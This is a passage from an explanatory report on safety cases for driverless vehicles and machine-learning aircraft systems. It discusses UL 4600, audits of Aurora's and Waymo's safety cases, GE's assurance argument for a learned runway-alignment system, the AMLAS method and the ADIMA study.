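Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan at the time of the crash. In July 2019 it published a framework for a safety case, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL, an American standards body, followed in 2020 with UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, including driverless cars. The standard requires a safety case, which both the developer and an independent assessor must check.

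UL 4600 lets developers choose their technology and design process. It emphasizes whether the safety case is "reasonably complete and well formed". A developer must keep a log of hazards, for example, but may use any reasonable method to find them. In a 2026 article, UL Standards & Engagement gives examples of questions a safety case should answer, such as what the vehicle does if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian steps into the road unexpectedly.

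*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor can be an employee of the developer, and the developer does not have to publish the case. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, want an independent team to examine the finished software itself.

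UL 4600 might have helped with the Tempe car's design. A complete safety case would have had to cover pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and a reviewer could have asked what replaced Volvo's braking system. But the NTSB noted before the standard was published that it was for finished driverless vehicles and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing unfinished ones, which is what Uber was doing.

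The third edition, from March 2023, added guidance for automated trucks and is the latest edition that UL Standards & Engagement describes. The article reports that a bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for automated trucks that cross state lines.

### Aurora's safety case and its auditors

In 2021, Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published the top four levels of claims in its safety case, but not the full evidence beneath them. Aurora (2022) put the number of claims at about 200 for driving with an operator on board and almost 500 for driving without one. Teams across the company collect evidence for each claim. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* distinguishes product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence. A board of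 senior leaders then decides whether to approve the case.

FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reported that completing Aurora's safety case was a critical step towards driverless operation between Dallas and Houston. Aurora was already expanding its driverless network when it hired the engineering firm Edge Case to audit the safety case in early 2026.

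The audit took three months. Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole safety case but checked only a sample of the claims, which it selected itself. It compared the work with UL 4600 and other standards and guidance, and concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with industry practice and actively maintained. In its announcement, Edge Case does not mention testing the trucks. It discloses that Aurora's chief executive sits on its board but says he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports.

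Sampling is much more likely to find a widespread problem than a single fatal one. If 10 of 500 claims have inadequate evidence and an auditor checks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 65%. If only one claim is bad, the chance falls to 10%. A random sample could have missed the Nimrod's H73, which was one hazard in a long list. Edge Case's announcement does not give its sample size, and a good auditor would concentrate on the most dangerous claims.

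Waymo (2025), a report from the driverless-taxi company, describes a different kind of audit, in which the testing company TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and checked that Waymo followed its procedures. They also visited the programme through which people give its cars extra information in unusual situations. The announcement describes no independent test of how the cars drive.

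Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for working with emergency services. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The warning went to developers in general, so it does not show that the review of Waymo was wrong, but reports of incidents on the road can reveal problems that a review of a company's programme may not.

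Torc, another truck developer, has also hired an outside reviewer, Edge Case, for a series of assessments (Torc, 2025). But there is still little agreement on how to judge a safety case, and *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls systematic methods for doing so underdeveloped.

### Miles, fleets and the option of stopping

Developers of driverless cars can gather direct evidence about accidents more easily than aircraft makers can. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 300 times the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does better would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which a fleet covering a million miles a week could drive in about six years. But Uber's 50,000 trips around an 11-mile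 loop totaled only about 560,000 miles, far too few to learn much about fatal crashes.

Regulators are starting to use evidence from fleets in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to assess self-driving vehicles' performance every year, and Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* describes the principles the government proposed in 2026 for these assessments. In the United States, Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that NHTSA has exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from some vehicle standards and can widen the company's permission to operate as the technology matures. NHTSA is also funding a three-year project to gather data for the first national performance standards. Aircraft makers could also introduce a learned function gradually, but they would have fewer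 aircraft to learn from and would need to show a much lower failure rate.

A car can also stop when its software fails. Arizona's rules for driverless cars give a complete stop as an example of a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state for a vehicle that can no longer drive itself. Stopping can still cause harm, as when some of the vehicles in NHTSA's warning blocked ambulances and firefighters. An aircraft has this simple fallback only on the ground. When approaching a runway, it can usually break off the landing and climb away, but a pilot or another system still has to fly it.

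## An assurance argument for learned runway alignment

An aircraft that has just touched down is moving too fast to stop at once, so a steering error can take it off the runway before the brakes have much effect. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, worked out how to argue that a neural network is safe enough to guide the steering at that moment. They work for GE companies and wrote the report for the FAA, though it is not FAA policy. The system is hypothetical, and they assigned it to level A to make it a harder test of their argument.

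### The system and its hazards

Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate perception units. Each unit contains a filter, which blocks images that differ too much from the training data, and a neural network. Like TaxiNet, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the centreline. The flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to calculate a correction, and the autopilot carries it out. In one version a pilot can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody supervises it.

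Paul and colleagues used an existing network and a public set of simulator images from Stanford University. The images show a single runway from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft, so units for the nose and left wing would need images of their own. The network's designers shrank each image to a grid of 8 by 16 grey squares to keep the network simple enough for a verification tool. After training on about 179,000 images, it had a mean squared error of between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under an overcast sky, but 15.7 at night. (This figure combines the errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show how far off the centreline the aircraft could end up.)

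The safety assessment starts with two catastrophic failures: losing lateral steering and steering wrongly. The perception units could cause the first if all three stop producing estimates, and the second if their combined estimates are misleading. Paul and colleagues also give two network-level examples. Slight noise or tilt in an image could lead to a wrong estimate, and a new or recalibrated camera could make ordinary images look unfamiliar, so that the filter blocks them and the network produces nothing. They note that the list is not exhaustive.

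A missing estimate can therefore be as dangerous as a wrong one, and a stricter filter is not necessarily a safer one.

### The three Overarching Properties

DO-178C lists many objectives for software developers to meet. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the FAA began an initiative in 2016 to find a minimum set of properties that would be enough for certification. The initiative produced the three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as another route to approval for software that does not fit existing standards.

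The first property, intent, means that the written specification correctly and completely captures what people want. One of Paul and colleagues' sample requirements is that the perception unit compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline. An aircraft parallel to the centreline but 15 metres to one side has an angle of zero, so a network could meet this requirement while a wheel ran onto the grass. A complete specification would also have to cover the sideways distance and limit the error in both measurements.

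Correctness means that the implementation meets its specification under foreseeable operating conditions. If the specification requires the same accuracy by day and by night, the Stanford network might fail at night and still pass on average, because three-quarters of the test images show other conditions.

Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the specification is harmless. For example, steering software might contain a maintenance routine that turns the nosewheel from side to side in the hangar, which would be disastrous at 70 knots. A reviewer who traces the code to its requirements will find the routine, and the developers can then remove it or show that it cannot run while the aircraft is moving.

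*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. Paul and colleagues refined them into premises about the network, its data and the equipment around it.

### Why harmlessness is hardest to show

A neural network has no separate routines for a reviewer to find. If the network accidentally learned from its training images to steer slightly away from shadows, that behaviour would be spread over many of the same weights it uses to locate the centreline. Nobody could trace the behaviour to a requirement, or remove it without damaging the rest.

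The GE team first tackled this problem in a level D study. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, considered a backup power supply for a flight recorder, with two networks that estimate the condition and charge of its battery. Since they could not examine the parts of a network one by one, they argued by contradiction:

1. The safety assessment has identified every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect.
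2. The requirements deal with each of these.
3. The component meets its requirements, as the argument for correctness has already shown.
4. So no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect, even if nobody can say where that part is.

The logic holds, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. If nobody thinks of shadows, the assessment will omit the network's tendency to avoid them, and the argument will still seem complete. Paul and colleagues called the method an ad hoc solution in 2023. In the 2026 report, they concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has found every failure condition.

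The second step also had to change for the runway system. A network can give a wrong estimate for an ordinary image it has not seen before, and no requirement on the network can rule this out. The new version therefore also accepts a requirement on equipment that receives the network's output. In this case, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

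### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim is that the network and its filter are safe to use as part of this aircraft system. This claim depends on the three properties, each of which depends on premises. Paul and colleagues let the applicant choose the evidence, so the last column of the table below gives the most likely source of evidence.

| Property | What has to be true | Likely source of evidence |
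|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements capture what people want, and someone can verify them | Independent check: a review against stakeholders' needs |
| Intent | The training data suit the expected conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | Model: analysis of its data |
| Intent | The network does not operate outside the scope of its training | Surrounding system: tests of the input filter |
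| Correctness | Developers trained the network properly on the intended data | Model: training records |
| Correctness | The data for the final tests represent the expected conditions | Independent check: a review of those data |
| Correctness | The network meets its requirements after training, and again on the flight computer | Model: results of the final tests |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment has found every relevant failure condition | Independent check: a review of the assessment |
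| Innocuity | A requirement on the component, or on equipment that uses its output, deals with each one | Surrounding system: the design and tests of the flight management system |

The argument covers only the network and its filter. Existing standards such as DO-178C apply to the cameras, flight management system and autopilot, and the argument assumes that these components meet their requirements. A fault in the flight management system could therefore undermine the claim about the network even if the network has no fault.

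The evidence needed also depends on the assurance level. For the level D battery networks, the GE team dropped the premise about malicious or incorrect training data and the one about training on the intended data. Training data serve roughly as low-level requirements, which developers of ordinary level D software do not have to check. At level A, both premises apply.

This is not yet an assurance case, because the 2026 report contains no evidence that the premises are true. The network's error scores would not be enough evidence. Paul and colleagues want the final tests to use data that the developers have not seen. They think this logical separation keeps the risk of undue influence low, however the engineers collect the development and test data. It prevents developers from tuning the network to the test, but if both sets come from the same simulated runway, neither will show how the network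 performs on a runway with worn markings.

### Four doubts about the argument

Paul and colleagues raised four questions about the runway system that forced them to revise their argument. These questions served as defeaters, although the team does not call them that.

The first problem is the heavy processing of the camera images. If the aircraft shrinks or brightens images differently from the computers used in training, the test results may no longer apply. The argument therefore assumes that the equipment ahead of the network processes images in exactly the same way during development, testing and flight. Other engineers then have to verify this assumption under the ordinary standards.

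The second doubt was whether anyone can write useful requirements for a network whose parts do not correspond to them. Paul and colleagues based their requirements on possible failures. To deal with distorted images, for instance, they required the training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in the expected conditions. This gives a reviewer something definite to check, but it applies to the data rather than the network's behaviour, and a network trained on tilted images can still handle them badly. It also doesn't cover variations that nobody has thought of.

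They also had to decide what counts as a failure, since a network isn't expected to be right every time. They chose to count any behaviour that could lead to a failure at a higher level of the system, even if that behaviour is normal for a network. This is sensible for safety, because an error can be fatal even when it falls within the network's expected error rate.

Finally, to handle wrong estimates when no human is watching, Paul and colleagues propose three perception units and an announcement when the units disagree. They describe this as a simple illustration of one possible remedy. It is the weakest part of the design, for three reasons.

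The three units can agree on a wrong estimate, in which case the system would give no warning. Suppose each unit is dangerously wrong on one landing in 10,000, and a landing counts as failed if at least two units are wrong. If the errors were independent, about three landings in 100 million would fail. But if just one error in a hundred affected all three units, shared errors alone would cause a failure on one landing in a million. The limit for catastrophic failures is about 1.5 in a billion for a 90-minute flight. Three networks trained on similar images could easily share more than one error in a hundred.

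An announcement also takes time, and how much depends on the length of a cycle, which Paul and colleagues do not give. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 70 knots would travel 36 metres before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate of the training images, it would travel 360 metres.

An announcement also does not steer the aircraft. If the system stops trusting all three units, it loses its lateral data, which the safety assessment also rates as catastrophic. A pilot might take over, but the unsupervised version has no pilot. The flight management system is supposed to combine the cameras' estimates with other sensor information, and a satellite or inertial estimate like those in Collins Aerospace's monitors could help, but the argument would then need evidence about that estimate too.

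Paul and colleagues leave several questions for later research: how to define an unusual image precisely enough to design the filter, how to test whether data represent complex conditions, and how to detect a network's failures during operation. They also ask how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for an ordinary sensor. Without that probability, nobody can show that a system meets the limit for catastrophic failures, however many perception units it has.

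### AMLAS and data that developers cannot see

The GE argument specifies what has to be true but leaves the work of getting there to the applicant. A method from the University of York covers that work in detail. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages. For the runway system, they might go like this:

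1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the aircraft's safety requirements the network has to satisfy, taking into account any backup and any pilot.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into measurable requirements for the network, such as estimating the distance from the centreline to within a metre in every permitted kind of light.
3. **Data management.** They specify, collect and check the images.
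4. **Model learning.** They train several candidate networks, test them and choose one, recording the reasons for each decision.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen network against its requirements, using images the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install it on the aircraft's equipment and test the two together.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims that the team fills in with its own evidence. The team has to use its data records, for example, to support a claim that the data are good enough for the safety requirements, whereas a checklist might only require that the records exist. The team also has to state its assumptions and compromises. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 items of safety evidence in the process.

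The second stage would expose the gap in GE's sample requirement, "Compute the angle", which gives a tester no figure to test against. Hawkins and colleagues insist on requirements for both performance and robustness, linked to the outputs that affect safety. Their examples include locating a feature in each image to within five pixels and continuing to work across a defined range of lighting.

The third stage is the most detailed. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with a separate requirement for each. Hawkins and colleagues check completeness for a network that recognises road signs by combining 43 types of sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data include no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developers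 can then collect one or explain why they don't need it.

For accuracy, they cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when the labels came from three specialists discussing each case until they agreed, rather than from a majority vote among the same specialists. Working separately, the specialists had apparently shared some mistakes or outvoted the one who was right.

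AMLAS is also stricter than GE about the final test data. The people who collect the data should look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and the developers should not learn what they find, because developers who know about one difficult image can train a network to handle that image without fixing the general problem. For the runway network, a separate team might look for tyre marks, low sun on a wet surface or another runway crossing the centreline. This gives better independence than splitting one set of simulator images in two.

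But AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument rests on the stated assumption that the safety requirements assigned to the component are correct, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system. A team could complete all six stages for each perception unit without learning how often the three units fail together. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning on a fixed dataset. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

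### ADIMA and a green light that looked blue

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) built a small system, ADIMA, and tried both EASA's process objectives and the Overarching Properties on it. ADIMA identifies a device plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring how the device's voltage changes with current. They tested it on coloured LEDs, for use in cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire.

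ADIMA uses two networks, a classifier that identifies the colour of the LED and an autoencoder that monitors for unfamiliar inputs. The autoencoder compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it, which it does badly when the input is unfamiliar. The classifier made no mistakes on the 1,600 measured curves used for training and validation. When Luettig and colleagues connected motors or left the socket empty, the classifier was wrong every time, usually with 100% confidence, but the autoencoder detected these cases.

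It was less good at judging wear, classing 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged ones as new. The requirement for judging an LED's health allowed only around 5% false positives and under 1% false negatives. Luettig and colleagues accepted the results because some new LEDs may have a short life and an aged one still lights up. That is reasonable for cabin lighting, but a level A assessor would probably want the requirement to make the same distinction.

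The most instructive error came from data that a third person collected to test the effects of temperature and cable length. The temperature measurements included a different type of green LED. This type behaves electrically like an ordinary blue LED, so the autoencoder raised no alarm at its curve. The team could not have discovered this by taking more measurements of the original LEDs.

Luettig and colleagues then wrote an argument for the level A version and marked the steps they could not support as defeaters.

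| Doubt | What the team did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operational design domain complete? | Analysed the factors that affect the voltage curve | No way to confirm that they had found every factor or rare case |
| Are the network's design and training settings adequate? | Recorded them for reviewers | No agreement on which settings and analyses are enough |
| Will the system recognise devices it was not built for? | Added the autoencoder and tested it on motors, empty sockets and faulty LEDs | No guidance on which other devices to consider |
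| Are there enough test data? | Wrote tests from the requirements and specified their data | No measure of sufficient coverage |
| Could the network do something harmful that nobody intended? | Planned noise tests, sensitivity analysis and a study of outliers | No assurance that the list of causes is complete |

The last doubt, which also applies to GE's argument for innocuity, is whether engineers have overlooked any hazards. The network here is small enough to run in a megabyte of memory. Its simplicity makes some of the other evidence easier to produce, but does not help engineers identify the hazards they have missed.

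EASA's objectives also exposed some of these problems. Luettig and colleagues did not cover 13 objectives or parts of objectives, including one on verifying that the operational design domain and the data are appropriate. Some of the 13 do not apply at level D, and others required plans that were outside the project. Unlike a list of the 13 gaps, the argument lets a reviewer see that the claims about intent and testing both depend on the missing data check, and that better paperwork elsewhere will not make up for it.

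The argument could also fit the system more closely. Luettig and colleagues judged that none of EASA's objectives on ethics, explanations and human factors applied, because ADIMA does not interact with the crew. They also found that the number of EASA objectives hardly changes between levels A and D, whereas they could omit part of their own argument for cabin lighting. However, a regulator has to agree to each new argument before it can judge the evidence. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) compared arguments for three machine-learning systems and found some common ground, but different strategies for different technologies and uses. An applicant could therefore reuse part of another applicant's argument structure but would still have to persuade the regulator that it suits the new system.
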